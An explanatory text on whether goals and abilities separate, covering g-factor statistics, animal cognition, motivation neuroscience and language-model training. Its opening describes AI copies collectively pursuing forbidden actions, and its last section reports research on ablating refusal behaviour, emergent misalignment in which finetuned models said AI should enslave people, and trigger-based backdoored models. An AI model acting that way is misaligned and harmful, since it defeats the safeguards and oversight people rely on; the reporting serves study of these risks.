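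Voting has a similar effect. Suppose 11 copies of an AI decide by majority whether to do something forbidden, and each copy votes independently. If each copy has a 10% chance of voting in favour, the group goes ahead about 0.03% of the time. If that chance is 60%, it goes ahead about 75% of the time. Voting therefore nearly eliminates occasional lapses, but makes the group more likely than a single copy to act on an inclination that most copies share.

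Hägele and colleagues note that averaging is often impractical when an AI acts in the world, because nobody can undo an action and try it again. But agents can check one another's plans before they act, and organisations already produce more consistent results than individuals do. At Hugging Face, one agent held another to a promise it was trying to put off, which made the group pursue a bad aim more coherently.

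The remaining bias could be harmless if developers had rewarded the right thing. Hägele and colleagues believe this was broadly true of their tests, where the right answer was also what the researchers wanted. Where the training objective is wrong, they expect the opposite of a hot mess, because as models improve, their variance shrinks and their behaviour gets closer to what training rewarded. The gap between what training rewarded and what people wanted does not shrink, and the researchers worry that it would come to dominate the error.

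## Specialised and general abilities in animals and people

People are the usual example of a general intelligence, and Müller and Cannon rely on that example when they expect a superintelligence to be able to question its goals. Their inference would be fairly strong if human intelligence were a single capacity, since a machine with that capacity would also have the abilities that come with it, including the ability to question goals. It would be weaker if the human mind were a collection of separate abilities that evolution happened to combine. Psychologists and biologists have argued about this for more than a century, much of the time about a statistic called the g factor.

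### Finding a g factor

In the early twentieth century, the psychologist Charles Spearman noticed that people who do well on one mental test usually do well on others, even when the tests seem to have little in common. Psychologists call this pattern of positive correlations the positive manifold. A correlation of 1 means scores on two tests rise and fall together perfectly, and 0 means they are unrelated. The table shows invented correlations between four tests.

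| | Vocabulary | Puzzles | Arithmetic | Memory span |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| **Vocabulary** | 1 | 0.56 | 0.48 | 0.40 |
| **Puzzles** | 0.56 | 1 | 0.42 | 0.35 |
| **Arithmetic** | 0.48 | 0.42 | 1 | 0.30 |
| **Memory span** | 0.40 | 0.35 | 0.30 | 1 |

Suppose that a single hidden factor explains all these correlations. Each test then has a loading, which is its own correlation with the factor, and the correlation between any two tests is the product of their loadings. To find the loading for vocabulary, multiply its correlations with puzzles and arithmetic, divide by the correlation between those two tests, and take the square root:

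√(0.56 × 0.48 / 0.42) = √0.64 = 0.8

The other loadings are 0.7 for puzzles, 0.6 for arithmetic and 0.5 for memory span. Squaring a test's loading gives the share of the variation in its scores that the factor accounts for. So g accounts for 64% of the variation in vocabulary scores, but only 25% in memory span, and about 44% on average across the tests. Real correlations never fit this neatly, so researchers use a computer to find the loadings that fit best.

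*The evolution of general intelligence* (Burkart, Schubiger and van Schaik, 2017), a review of research on people and animals, reports that a general factor, g, typically explains around 40% of the variation in human test scores. The finding is very well established, with one analysis covering more than 460 data sets. g also predicts success at school and work, and health, better than specific abilities alone. But more than half of the variation in scores comes from narrower abilities and peculiarities of the individual tests.

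### One factor without one mechanism

The correlations between tests don't show that g is a single ability behind every kind of thinking, because a g factor can appear without one. Suppose that people differ in attention, working memory and the ability to switch between tasks, and that these three are uncorrelated. One test depends equally on attention and working memory, another on working memory and switching, and a third on switching and attention. No process contributes to all three tests, but any two tests share half of what they depend on, so they have a correlation of 0.5. The same calculation as before then gives every test a loading of about 0.71, and a g factor that accounts for half the variation.

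Process overlap theory, developed by the psychologists Kristof Kovacs and Andrew Conway, holds that each test draws on several processes, some specialised and some, such as working memory, that many other tests also need. On this theory, g summarises the overlap but does not cause anything. Burkart and colleagues report an average correlation of 0.72 between working memory and g. We would expect such a correlation if many tests depend on working memory, but also if there is a single general capacity.

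Han van der Maas and colleagues proposed a different explanation in 2006, the mutualism model. They assume that a young child's mental processes start out independent and then help one another develop. For example, a good memory helps a child learn more words, and knowing more words helps her remember what she reads. In the model, the abilities are correlated by adulthood even though they never had a common source.

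Whatever its cause, g doesn't measure how broad anyone's abilities are. *General intelligence disentangled via a generality metric for natural and artificial intelligence* points out that the g factor describes a population, not an individual. If everyone in a town had exactly the same abilities, there would be no differences to correlate and so no g factor, however broad each person's abilities were. A box of pocket calculators, some with weak batteries, could have a strong g factor for speed at adding, multiplying and finding square roots, even though a calculator can do hardly anything else.

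This matters because the restated risk argument is about breadth of ability. The positive manifold gives some support to ranking people on a single scale, with plenty of exceptions, but much less to ranking people, dolphins and language models together. Chilson and Schwitzgebel, who reject a single scale for AI, say that IQ-test puzzles can at best track wider abilities within one species.

### A mind made of modules

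Massive modularity is the hypothesis that the mind consists entirely of modules, each of which evolved to solve a particular problem. In the philosopher Jerry Fodor's classic description, a module works quickly and automatically on one kind of information, and what the rest of the mind knows does not affect it. In some optical illusions, for example, you can measure two lines, find that they are the same length, and still see one as longer.

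Food-caching birds' memory for where they hid their food is one of the best-known specialised abilities. Clark's nutcracker, a North American relative of the crow, buries tens of thousands of pine seeds in autumn and finds many of them months later. In 1995, Deborah Olson and colleagues compared its memory with that of three related species. The nutcrackers were the best at remembering locations but not at remembering colours. According to Burkart and colleagues, adaptations like this typically don't carry over to problems they did not evolve to solve.

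Evolution gives a plausible reason to expect minds to be full of such specialists. Natural selection can add a module for a recurring problem without disturbing anything else, and the module can work with very little brain tissue. A general ability to learn needs more tissue, which uses a lot of energy, and an animal that relies on it might learn something useless or learn too slowly to survive.

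But Burkart and colleagues say there is little direct evidence of separate neural units for separate functions, even in invertebrates. New functions seem to arise mostly through the reuse of existing tissue. Many supporters of massive modularity also use "module" more loosely than Fodor did, to include specialised systems for learning and even a central system that controls the others. In this looser sense, massive modularity is compatible with general intelligence, and the dispute is largely about what "module" means.

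A skill can also look like a module without having evolved as one. An experienced chess player sees good moves quickly and with little effort, although nobody thinks evolution prepared us for chess. Burkart and colleagues call such learned skills secondary modules. Chimpanzees from communities that use tools automatically see a stick as a possible tool, while genetically similar chimpanzees from other communities don't.

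These learned skills can make a general ability hard to detect in test scores. Suppose two equally bright children grow up to be a violinist and an accountant. If we test both adults on the violin and on tax law, each will do very well on one test and badly on the other, which will look like evidence of separate modules. So the presence or absence of a correlation doesn't prove whether abilities have one source or evolved separately.

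### Test batteries for animals

Researchers look for g in animals by giving a set of tasks to many members of one species. They can also compare the average performance of different species. The table gives some of the results Burkart and colleagues collected.

| Animals | Tests | Result |
|---|---|---|
| 56 mice | 5 learning tasks | One factor explains 38% of the variation |
| 60 mice | 6 tasks, plus controls for activity and stress | No general factor, and the largest explains 19% |
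| 68 border collies | 6 tasks, including detours round a barrier | A general factor explains 17% |
| 16 New Zealand robins | 6 tasks | One factor explains 34% |
| 99 chimpanzees | 13 physical and social tasks | A general factor, with an estimated heritability of 53% |
| 23 great apes from four species | 8 physical tasks | No general factor, though some individuals did well throughout |
| 62 primate species | Published reports of 5 kinds of behaviour, including tool use and deception | One factor explains 65% of the variation between species |

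Most of these results favour some kind of general factor. But Poirier, Kozlovsky and colleagues (2020), in *How general is cognitive ability in non-human animals?*, pooled 555 correlations between pairs of tasks and found an average of only 0.185 (95% confidence interval 0.087 to 0.287). An animal's score on one task therefore typically accounts for about 3% of the variation in another, the square of 0.185. They conclude that there is relatively weak support for general intelligence in animals.

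A weak average correlation and an impressive general factor can come from the same data. Many animal studies use principal component analysis, which finds the weighted combination of scores that captures as much of the variation as possible. If there are n tasks and each pair has the same correlation r, the first component explains a share of

(1 + (n − 1) × r) / n

For six tasks with correlations of 0.185, the first component explains 32% of the variance, close to the figures that researchers have reported as evidence for g in mice. If the correlations were all zero, it would still explain 17%. Chance raises the figure further in a small sample, and with six unrelated tasks given to 16 birds it would typically be around a third, so the robins' 34% is not strong evidence of a general factor by itself. Better evidence is that every task loads on the first component in the same direction, which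 would happen by chance about once in 32 tries with six unrelated tasks.

The confidence interval for Poirier and colleagues' average correlation is entirely above zero. So the animal evidence suggests that abilities are somewhat correlated, though far less than in the human tests.

An animal that does well on one task may do poorly on another, even when both are meant to measure the same ability. *A single factor explanation for associative learning performance on colour discrimination problems* reports that pheasants' scores on similar learning tasks were only weakly related, with three of six correlations reaching statistical significance. Völter, Tinklenberg and colleagues looked at several measures of inhibitory control, the ability to hold back a tempting response, and found no clear pattern suggesting a common ability. If self-control in animals is not a single ability, intelligence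 probably isn't either.

### Apes and young children

The best-known comparison of people with other apes is a 2007 study by Esther Herrmann and colleagues, who gave 16 tasks to 106 chimpanzees, 32 orangutans and 105 children aged about two and a half. Some tasks concerned the physical world, such as tracking a hidden reward or judging which of two amounts was larger. Others were social, such as following someone's gaze or learning a solution by watching. The children and the chimpanzees both got roughly 68% of the physical trials right. On the social tasks, the children got about 74% right and the apes about half that.

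The result suggests that at this age our advantage over apes lies mainly in learning from and communicating with others, since greater general intelligence should have put the children ahead on both kinds of task. Social learning could be a specialised ability with very general effects, because a child who learns well from other people can pick up almost anything those people know. However, the experimenters were human, and this may have made the social tasks harder for the apes.

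Herrmann and colleagues later reanalysed the results for individual children and chimpanzees and found no g factor in either group. But another team gave 13 of the tasks to 99 chimpanzees and found one, and they got similar results when they retested 86 of the animals two years later. The methods of analysis partly explain the disagreement. Herrmann and colleagues had sorted the tasks into categories before they looked for factors. Some analyses also "rotate" the factors, which makes narrower groupings easier to see but can break up a general factor. In the study of 99 chimpanzees, the general factor was clear in the unrotated analysis but seemed to be missing from the rotated one.

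### Whether animal g is general intelligence

Several commentaries appeared alongside Burkart and colleagues' review. Arden and Zietsch (2017) titled theirs *An all-positive correlation matrix is not evidence of domain-general intelligence*. In *General intelligence does not help us understand cognitive evolution*, Shuker, Barrett and colleagues (2017) say that general intelligence is a statistical abstraction, not a cognitive trait, and that we can't infer from it how minds work or how they evolved.

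They are right that correlations alone are not enough, and Burkart and colleagues accept that a statistical factor needs independent support. Healthy animals might do well at everything because they see better or are less frightened of the apparatus. To check this, one team gave 43 mice 21 extra tests, including balance, running speed and response to stress. General activity, physical ability and direct measures of fear didn't explain g, although mice with a high g explored more.

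Other studies of mice give stronger evidence. In one experiment, working-memory training raised the animals' scores on a standard set of learning tasks, largely by improving their selective attention. Another study, which only measured correlations, found that mice with a high g were also better at working out what an unfamiliar item meant by ruling out the familiar ones. Neither result would be expected if mouse intelligence were a collection of isolated modules.

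Process overlap theory would also predict the training result, since improving a shared process should help with every task that uses it. The mouse studies are therefore evidence for abilities that many tasks use, but they don't show whether there is one such ability or several. The shared process may also differ between species. *Intra-individual variation in performance on novel variants of similar tasks* mentions a proposal that animals may rely more on learning by association in these tests, while people may be more likely to look for rules.

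Comparisons between species are also more favourable to Burkart and colleagues' view. Primate species that do well on one kind of task tend to do well on others, and they tend to have larger brains and more self-control. If their abilities came from independent modules, each species would be more likely to have its own pattern of strengths, suited to its way of life. However, two studies that compared individual apes and monkeys from several species found no general factor. Burkart and colleagues suggest that individual scores are too noisy, and some of the species too similar, to reveal one. This is possible, but it makes their view harder to test.

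### The digger wasp

Philosophers and computer scientists often use the digger wasp *Sphex* to show how mindless a clever-looking routine can be. The wasp paralyses a cricket as food for her young, drags it to the edge of her burrow, goes inside to check the burrow, and comes out to pull the cricket in. If someone moves the cricket a few inches while she is inside, she drags it back to the edge and goes in to check again. According to the usual story, she will repeat this endlessly, and one experimenter moved the cricket forty times without any change in her routine. Douglas Hofstadter coined "sphexish" for this kind of mechanical behaviour, and the philosopher Daniel Dennett made the wasp famous in discussions of free will.

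Keijzer (2013), in *The Sphex story*, traced the anecdote to the French naturalist Henri Fabre, who published it in 1879. Fabre saw a wasp repeat the routine forty times. But when he then tried a colony some distance away, the wasps pulled the cricket straight in after he had moved it two or three times. Fabre treated these wasps as exceptions, perhaps because he believed that instincts were fixed.

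Later results were also mixed. Around 1900, the American entomologists George and Elizabeth Peckham tested a related wasp on three days, and she gave up the routine after four, four and seven moves. The Dutch biologist Gerard Baerends got another species to repeat the routine up to twenty times before it changed its behaviour. In the largest test, published in 1985, Jane Brockmann put the prey in up to 15 different positions for each of 31 wasps. Twelve repeated the visit every time, ten stopped repeating it and pulled the prey in, five stopped looking for the prey, and four did not finish for other reasons.

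Many of the wasps keep repeating the routine for a long time, but endless repetition is not the rule, and the repetition may have a purpose. Some digger wasps use the visit to the burrow to turn round, so that they come out head first and can grab the prey. Brockmann thought that repositioning the prey was almost certainly useful, because it can get stuck in the burrow if the wasp pulls it in badly. One wasp's caterpillar slid away six times on a steep slope. On the seventh attempt she gripped it by the middle, held it above the opening with her legs while she turned, and pulled it in.

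Baerends also found that his wasps looked after several nests at once. They visited each nest to check how much food was left, and remembered this, sometimes until the next day, when deciding how many caterpillars to bring. This memory is sophisticated but specialised, and very different from the behaviour of the automaton in the story.

Keijzer points out that the popular version of the story comes from a 1963 book by an engineer, Dean Wooldridge. Wooldridge left out the Peckhams' contrary result, which his apparent source described in the same paragraph. Four years after Keijzer's article, Burkart and colleagues still used a version of the story as an example of inflexible behaviour. The story is a handy picture of what a narrow optimiser might be like, but it is poor evidence about insects.

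### Bumblebees that move a ball

Bumblebees have brains of about a million neurons, but they can learn tasks with no obvious counterpart in the wild. In an experiment published in 2017, Olli Loukola and colleagues trained bees to move a small ball to the centre of a platform in return for sugar water. Bees that watched a trained bee do this learned the task better than bees that saw the ball moved by a hidden magnet, and much better than bees that had no demonstration.

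The observers also did more than copy the demonstrator. In one version, the researchers used three balls and fixed the two nearest to the centre in place, so the demonstrator always moved the furthest one. When the observers had their turn and all three balls could move, they usually chose the nearest, even when it was a different colour from the one they had seen moved.

This is good evidence that flexible learning doesn't require a big brain, but it is not strong evidence for general reasoning. A bee that has learned that balls belong in the centre, and prefers less work, could choose the nearest ball without reasoning about the problem as a person might. One task also can't show breadth. We would have to know what else the same bees could do with what they had learned.

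### Savants

The clearest human examples of great ability in one area without broad competence are people with savant syndrome, who have a remarkable skill alongside a serious developmental or other mental disability. The skill is often in music, drawing, arithmetic or calendar calculation (naming the day of the week for a date perhaps centuries away). Many savants are autistic, though most autistic people do not have savant syndrome.

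Kim Peek, who inspired the film *Rain Man*, remembered the contents of thousands of books but relied on his father for everyday tasks such as getting dressed. The linguists Neil Smith and Ianthi Tsimpli studied a man called Christopher, who could read and translate more than a dozen languages but couldn't look after himself. Learning languages usually seems like a sign of high general intelligence, so Christopher's case is an especially good example of why we shouldn't infer broad ability from excellence at one task.

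These cases show that a person can be far better than almost everyone else in a complex field while lacking many ordinary abilities. They don't refute the g factor, which describes a tendency and allows for exceptions. They also don't show that every mind has a separate module for languages or calendars, since a savant may reach the same answers as other people by an unusual route, after years of intense practice.

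### What unfamiliar problems seem to need

Nutcrackers and calendar calculators do very well at problems that keep the same form. A nutcracker's seeds are in different places each year, but the task is always to find them. For such problems, a specialised ability can be as good as a general one, or better, because it is quick and reliable.

An unfamiliar problem is harder for a specialist, because the animal has neither evolved nor learned a solution to it. It has to use something it learned or evolved for another purpose, which seems to require abilities that work for more than one task. The mice that did well at difficult reasoning tasks fit this idea. A more direct test would be to teach animals a solution in one area and see whether they could apply it in another, and whether those with a high g did so more often. When Burkart and colleagues wrote their review, they knew of no such test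 in rodents or primates.

Broad learners also depend on specialised help. An animal that could learn anything from anything would face the frame problem of deciding what is relevant. Burkart and colleagues describe how evolution and upbringing narrow the choice. An animal that eats berries may notice small red things when it is hungry and hiding places when a hawk appears. Young orangutans are very wary of objects they have not seen their mother or other familiar orangutans handle. Monkeys readily learn to fear snakes but not flowers. The best-supported view is therefore that a mind has some specialised abilities and some that it can use almost anywhere.

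This weakens the inference from people to machines without refuting it. If human abilities are correlated because they helped one another develop during childhood, a system that develops differently could have a different mix of abilities. But if unfamiliar problems always require the same few shared processes, a machine that solves them well may have to use those processes too. Biology can't settle which is right for a designed system, because evolution and developers work under different constraints. Every gram of brain tissue needs energy, and evolution could only build on what was already there, whereas a developer can copy a program cheaply or connect a hundred specialised ones.

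None of these tests measured the ability that matters most to Müller and Cannon, which is judging which goals are worth having. In each test, the experimenter had already decided what counted as success, such as finding the food or completing the pattern. A high score therefore shows that an animal or person is good at reaching a goal someone else has set, but not whether they are also good at judging goals.

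## Whether goals and ability come apart in brains and in trained models

The orthogonality thesis would be easier to believe about real minds if what a mind wants could change without changing its abilities. Neuroscientists look for this kind of separation in dissociations, cases where one capacity changes or disappears while another stays intact.

A single dissociation can mislead. A tired student may fail at calculus but still add up a bill only because calculus is harder, not because it uses a different part of the brain. A double dissociation is better evidence, and would also require someone who can do the calculus but can't add up the bill. For goals and abilities, this means finding some minds whose motives changed while their abilities stayed the same, and others where the reverse happened. Even then, the two could affect each other, just as a car's steering and engine can break separately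 but power steering stops helping when the engine stops.

### Rats that suddenly want salt

Robinson and Berridge (2013), in *Instant Transformation of Learned Repulsion into Motivational "Wanting"*, taught 12 rats to dislike a metal lever. Whenever the lever slid into the cage, a tube put water about three times as salty as the sea into the rat's mouth. A second lever came with sugar water, and a third with nothing. The rats nibbled the sugar lever but turned away from the salt lever, and sometimes pressed themselves against the opposite wall.

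The researchers then gave the rats drugs that mimic a severe shortage of salt, a state none of them had ever experienced. The first time the salt lever appeared the next day, without any salt water, the rats approached it, sniffed it and nibbled it. They hadn't tasted salt in their new state, so they couldn't have learned that they would now enjoy it. Their interest in the other two levers did not change. When their salt levels returned to normal, they partly went back to avoiding the salt lever.

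Robinson and Berridge explain this with a formula. If we leave out rewards further in the future, the attraction of a cue is

V = r + log κ

where r is the value the animal has learned to give the cue, and κ depends on the present state of its body and brain. In the state in which the rat learned about the lever, κ is 1, so log κ is 0 and the attraction equals the learned value. Suppose the learned value is −2 and the salt shortage raises κ to 20. The natural logarithm of 20 is about 3, so the attraction becomes about 1 and the rat approaches.

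Other laboratories have found similar effects. *A Neural Computational Model of Incentive Salience* describes experiments in which rats that were short of salt sought out a sour or bitter taste that had previously been mixed with it. But Robinson and Berridge acknowledge that in some earlier studies, rats in this state did not act to get salt until they had tasted it again.

The rats' motive reversed while their knowledge that the lever went with salt stayed the same, so the experiment is a good example of a dissociation between the two. It is less clear that any *final* goal changed, because a single utility function can give salt more value when the body needs it, just as it can give food more value when the animal is hungry. The experiment shows that an animal can revalue something without relearning what it knows about it. This makes a change of final goal more plausible but isn't an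 example of one.

### Mice that learn but don't act

Mice that cannot make dopamine, a chemical messenger in the brain, hardly move or eat. *Dopamine Signaling in the Dorsal Striatum Is Essential for Motivated Behaviors* (Palmiter, 2008) reports that they starve by four weeks of age unless they receive L-dopa, which the brain turns into dopamine. Each dose restores their activity and feeding for about ten hours.

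In *Distinguishing Whether Dopamine Regulates Liking, Wanting, and/or Learning About Rewards* (2005), Robinson, Sandstrom and colleagues used these mice to test whether an animal can learn about food without being motivated to seek it. They put the mice in a T-shaped maze with food in one arm. They gave some of the mice caffeine, which makes them active without restoring dopamine. *Espresso reward learning, hold the dopamine* (2005), a commentary on the experiment, explains that on a later day, after a dose of L-dopa, the mice given caffeine showed what they had learned. The researchers concluded that mice need dopamine to seek rewards, but not to like them or learn about them.

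The same laboratory got a less clear result with levers. In *Viral restoration of dopamine signaling to the dorsal striatum restores instrumental conditioning*, Robinson, Rainwater and colleagues (2006) gave ten of these mice two levers, one of which delivered food. Five mice received L-dopa for 12 days while the other five received caffeine, and then all ten received L-dopa for another 12 days. If the caffeine group had learned which lever worked and lacked only the motivation to press it, those mice should have preferred it as soon as they got L-dopa. The researchers report that mice without dopamine were unable to learn this task, although they attribute the problem to a lack of motivation to obtain food. A mouse that isn't interested in food may pay little attention to which lever produces it, so low motivation could itself prevent learning.

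Dopamine probably affects learning in other ways too. The review *Updating dopamine reward signals* cites hundreds of studies in which interfering with dopamine harmed learning, including some where poor performance can't explain the harm. Dopamine also isn't necessary for every motive. *Limbic control over the homeostatic need for sodium* reports that blocking dopamine receptors in the nucleus accumbens, part of the brain's reward system, didn't affect animals' appetite for salt.

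A milder change can reduce motivation without affecting learning. *Schizophrenia-associated 22q11.2 deletion elevates striatal acetylcholine and disrupts thalamostriatal projections* describes mice with a genetic deletion that models one linked to schizophrenia in people. They learned to press a lever for food about as well as their littermates, and drank as much sweetened milk when they didn't have to work for it. But when each reward required more presses than the last, they pressed less and earned fewer rewards.

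### Patients who can think but rarely start anything

Some people lose their drive after damage to the basal ganglia, a group of structures deep in the brain. *Auto-Activation Deficit* (Laplane and Dubois, 2001) describes patients who start very little on their own and often feel that their minds are empty, but can respond normally when someone prompts them.

Michel Habib's *Athymhormia and Disorders of Motivation in Basal Ganglia Disease* describes a 60-year-old professor who used to start work as early as three in the morning. After several tiny strokes on both sides of his brain, he would sit silently in front of a doctor until asked a question, then give a brief, sensible answer. When the doctor asked what he had been thinking about, he said he had been thinking about nothing. This went on for more than seven years, and he never seemed bored or depressed. His memory was intact and his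 general intelligence was high. Another patient, a 19-year-old woman, got badly sunburnt on a beach because she stayed where she was when her umbrella's shade moved away from her.

*Disconnecting force from money* (2008) reports a more controlled test of 13 such patients and 13 people with Parkinson's disease. Both groups could squeeze a hand grip harder or more gently on instruction. When a harder squeeze won more money, the patients' skin responded to the sums on offer as much as the other group's did, which suggests that the money affected them emotionally. But the patients didn't squeeze harder for larger sums.

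*Dopamine reverses reward insensitivity in apathy following globus pallidus lesions* (Adam, Leff and colleagues, 2013) describes KD, a 41-year-old man whose IQ was normal after two small strokes. He lost his job and then didn't make the effort to claim unemployment benefit. In one test, a light turned from red to amber to green, and he won more money the sooner he looked at a target after it turned green. Looking too early cost him a small fine, so winning a lot meant guessing when green would come. Healthy volunteers moved their eyes early enough to be guessing on 42% of trials, but KD did so on only 8%. An hour after a dose of L-dopa, his figure rose from 14% at the start of the session to 43% at the end. Longer treatment with another dopamine drug, ropinirole, made him less apathetic and more sociable. The change was strikingly fast and large, though KD is only one man, and a patient who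 expects a drug to help may try harder.

The opposite pattern also occurs. *Fronto-Subcortical Circuits for Cognition and Motivation* (Riveros, Bakchine and colleagues, 2019) follows LD, a 26-year-old kitchen worker whose circulation failed after a heroin overdose. He came out of a coma with almost no drive and serious problems in planning and switching between tasks. Between 15 months and three years after the overdose, his scores for loss of drive and emotional indifference improved by about 75%, and he started choosing films and going shopping by himself. His planning and mental flexibility improved only slightly. The paper also mentions two patients with damage to different parts of the same structure, the pallidum. One lost his drive but had no planning problems, while the other had planning problems but kept his drive. Together they form a double dissociation, although two people with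 different injuries are a small sample.

The patients' intellects were not always as intact as the summaries suggest. Laplane, Baulac and colleagues (1984), in *Pure psychic akinesia with bilateral lesions of basal ganglia*, found normal intellectual capacities in all three of their patients. But on a card-sorting test that required working out hidden rules, the professor hadn't found the first rule after 50 tries. Laplane, Levasseur and colleagues describe eight patients who kept their intellectual function, yet scans of seven of them showed relatively low activity in the prefrontal cortex, an area important for planning. De Witte, Engelborghs and colleagues (2008), in *Disrupted Auto-Activation, Dysexecutive and Confabulating Syndrome*, report a patient who had lost self-activation, had problems with planning and control, and made up false memories.

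These patients are good evidence that reasoning and drive can be separated, but even a perfect separation would not be quite what the orthogonality thesis is about. KD lost motivation in general rather than swapping one goal for another, and a person who can reason but doesn't act is nearly the opposite of a paperclip maximiser. By Legg and Hutter's measure, which depends on how much reward an agent collects, KD's strokes made him less intelligent, whatever his IQ.

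### New urges and missing empathy

Some patients gain motives. Ropinirole, the drug that helped KD, is a dopamine agonist, which means it imitates dopamine in the brain. Doctors often prescribe agonists for Parkinson's disease, and some patients who take them start to gamble, shop, eat or seek sex compulsively. Daniel Weintraub and colleagues reported in 2010 that, among 3,090 people with Parkinson's, about 17% of those taking an agonist had at least one of these problems, compared with about 7% of the others. The comparison wasn't randomised, and younger patients are both more likely to get agonists and more prone to these problems. But the urges often fade when patients stop taking the drug, which suggests that it is at least partly responsible.

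These cases are closer to a change of goal. A man who has never been interested in gambling may start betting every day and hide his losses from his family, which takes planning and an understanding of what they will notice.

Most of the new urges are exaggerated versions of common ones, but some are odd. Some people on dopamine drugs spend hours sorting objects or taking them apart for no purpose. Habib mentions a patient with damaged basal ganglia who felt an absolute need to count until he reached a multiple of nine. This resembles the philosophers' example of someone who wants to count grains of sand, although we don't know whether the patient valued counting for its own sake.

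Researchers can also compare people without changing them. If intelligence made people care about others, psychopathy, which involves a lack of empathy and remorse, should be much rarer among very intelligent people. A 2013 meta-analysis of 48 samples by Ernest O'Boyle and colleagues found almost no relationship between intelligence and psychopathy. A larger 2019 meta-analysis by Olga Sánchez de Ribera and colleagues found a correlation of about −0.07. At that correlation, people two standard deviations above average in intelligence (roughly the top 2%) would on average be only 0.14 standard deviations below average in psychopathy.

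This counts against both the popular idea of the evil genius and the hope that intelligence makes people kinder. But both findings concern differences between people, so they are weak evidence about a mind far more intelligent than any person. Psychopathy is also a mixture of traits, including impulsiveness, and two people with the same score can want very different things.

### Abilities that depend on motives

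Other evidence suggests that motives and abilities are hard to separate. In 1985, Paul Eslinger and Antonio Damasio described an accountant known as EVR. When he was 35, surgeons removed a brain tumour along with parts of his frontal lobes. His IQ afterwards was still well above average, but he went bankrupt after going into business with a disreputable partner, lost several jobs, and could spend hours deciding where to have dinner. Jeffrey Saver and Damasio later found that he could still think of ways to handle a social situation, predict the consequences, and reason well about moral dilemmas.

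If intelligence is skill at finding and using means to one's ends, EVR had lost a lot of it, though his case looks at first like another one of intact ability with damaged motives. Damasio's explanation is that feelings normally help us discard bad options quickly, so a person without the right feelings has too many left to compare. If so, a change in EVR's emotions made him worse at pursuing almost any goal, including the goals he still had. A machine might be able to choose between options without feelings, since an expected-utility maximiser can compare them by their scores, but it would still need some quick way to decide which options to score.

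Intelligence also goes with patience. Noah Shamosh and Jeremy Gray combined 24 studies in 2008 and found a correlation of about −0.23 between intelligence and delay discounting, the tendency to value a reward less the longer one has to wait for it. Psychologists often describe this tendency with the formula

value now = A / (1 + kD)

where A is the amount, D is the delay, and k is higher for less patient people. Suppose someone can have $100 today or $120 in 30 days. If her k is 0.005 per day, the later reward is worth about $104 to her now, and she waits. If her k is 0.01, it is worth about $92, and she takes the $100.

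A person may have a high k because her goals differ and she cares less about next month, or because she is less able to compare the two rewards, which takes imagination and working memory. The correlation of 0.23 doesn't distinguish between these explanations, and it accounts for only about 5% of the variation.

Curiosity affects ability more directly. In a study published in 2014, Matthias Gruber and colleagues asked volunteers how curious they were about the answers to trivia questions, showed them the answers, and later gave them a surprise memory test. The volunteers remembered about 71% of the answers they had been curious about and 54% of the others. They were also slightly better at remembering unrelated faces shown while they waited for an answer they were curious about. Over a lifetime, differences in what people want to know could produce very different abilities.

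Patience and curiosity help with a wide range of goals, so the link between these motives and intelligence is compatible with the orthogonality thesis. A paperclip maximiser would have instrumental reasons to wait for larger rewards and to find things out. But an instrumental reason is useful only to an agent intelligent enough to recognise it. An infant can't work out that exploring will pay off in 20 years, so evolution had to make exploring enjoyable for its own sake. A learning machine could have the same problem early in its development.

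### Byrnes's learning and steering parts

The AI safety researcher Steven Byrnes has proposed an account of the brain that fits many of these findings. He divides the brain into a learning subsystem and a steering subsystem. The learning subsystem, which includes the cortex and makes up more than 90% of the human brain's volume, starts with almost no knowledge and builds a model of the world during life. The steering subsystem, mainly the hypothalamus and brainstem, contains innate drives such as hunger and the desire for company, and sends the learning subsystem signals about what is going well or badly.

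In Byrnes's account of the salt experiment, the rat's learning subsystem predicts that the lever means salt, whether or not the rat needs any. The steering subsystem tracks the body's salt level, and depending on that level, the same prediction can make the rat retreat one day and approach the next. This explains how the rat could want something it had only ever disliked.

If Byrnes is right, a developer who copied the learning subsystem could connect it to a very different steering subsystem and get a mind with humanlike abilities and inhuman motives. Goals could vary a great deal in his model, but not completely freely, because the mind would still need some drives that help it learn. Byrnes thinks curiosity may be one of them.

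This remains a hypothesis. Neuroscientists disagree about how much of the cortex's organisation is innate, and the salt experiment doesn't test his division against other explanations, such as Robinson and Berridge's formula. The patients who can't turn a reward into effort also suggest that more than two parts matter, because something has to connect what a brain values with what it does.

### Changing a model's conduct after it has learned

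Language model developers train knowledge and behaviour separately to some extent. Pre-training on a large amount of text gives a model much of its knowledge. Post-training then shapes its behaviour, for example by teaching it to follow instructions and refuse dangerous requests.

Researchers can compare the same model before and after post-training, which nobody can do with a brain. When OpenAI did this with GPT-4 in 2023, post-training had greatly changed the model's conduct, but its average score on multiple-choice exam questions had barely changed, from 73.7% to 74.0%. However, its confidence in its answers had become a worse guide to whether they were right. Developers now also use post-training to improve reasoning, so pre-training and post-training no longer correspond neatly to ability and conduct.

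In 2024, Andy Arditi and colleagues ran a more precise experiment on 13 open chat models. In each model's activations, the numbers it computes while processing text, they found a single pattern that largely controlled whether the model refused a harmful request. When they removed this pattern, the models mostly complied, and their scores on tests of knowledge and mathematics hardly changed.

This is strong evidence of a dissociation, but refusing is a fairly simple behaviour. A model that stops refusing may not have acquired a new goal, just as a shop assistant who stops asking for proof of age may not want children to drink alcohol.

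### Narrow training with broad effects

In 2025, Jan Betley and colleagues reported a much broader change in conduct, which they called emergent misalignment. They trained GPT-4o on 6,000 examples in which an assistant answers a coding request with insecure code and doesn't mention the security flaws. When they then asked the model selected questions about other subjects, about 20% of its answers were misaligned, including some that said AI should enslave people. The original model gave no misaligned answers to these questions. When the user in the training examples asked for insecure code for a legitimate reason, such as a computer security class, the effect almost disappeared. So the model seems to have learned something about what sort of assistant writes insecure code, and not just how to write it.

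Later researchers have found the effect in many other models. *Activation Steering Induces Emergent Misalignment* (2026) summarises work in which bad medical advice, risky financial advice or reckless suggestions about extreme sports had similar effects on Qwen, Llama and Gemma models. An extremely small addition to a model can be enough to produce the effect. Researchers have also trained reasoning models to become misaligned in response to a particular trigger. These backdoored models are an unusually clear example of conduct changing while ability stays the same, because one model with the same knowledge behaves well or badly depending on whether the trigger is present.

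*Activation Steering for Aligned Open-ended Generation without Sacrificing Coherence* (2026) also provides some evidence about what changes inside a misaligned model. The researchers took a version of Llama-3.3-70B trained on risky financial advice and used two methods to push its activations towards a pattern they had linked to honesty in the original model.

| | Misaligned answers | Average alignment score | Honesty score |
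|---|---|---|---|
| **Original model** | 0% | 98.7 | 56.3% |
| **After training on risky financial advice** | 40.7% | 45.2 | 46.2% |
| **Steered towards honesty, one method** | 24.2% | 60.9 | 79.4% |
| **Steered towards honesty, the other method** | 20.8% | 60.6 | 74.6% |
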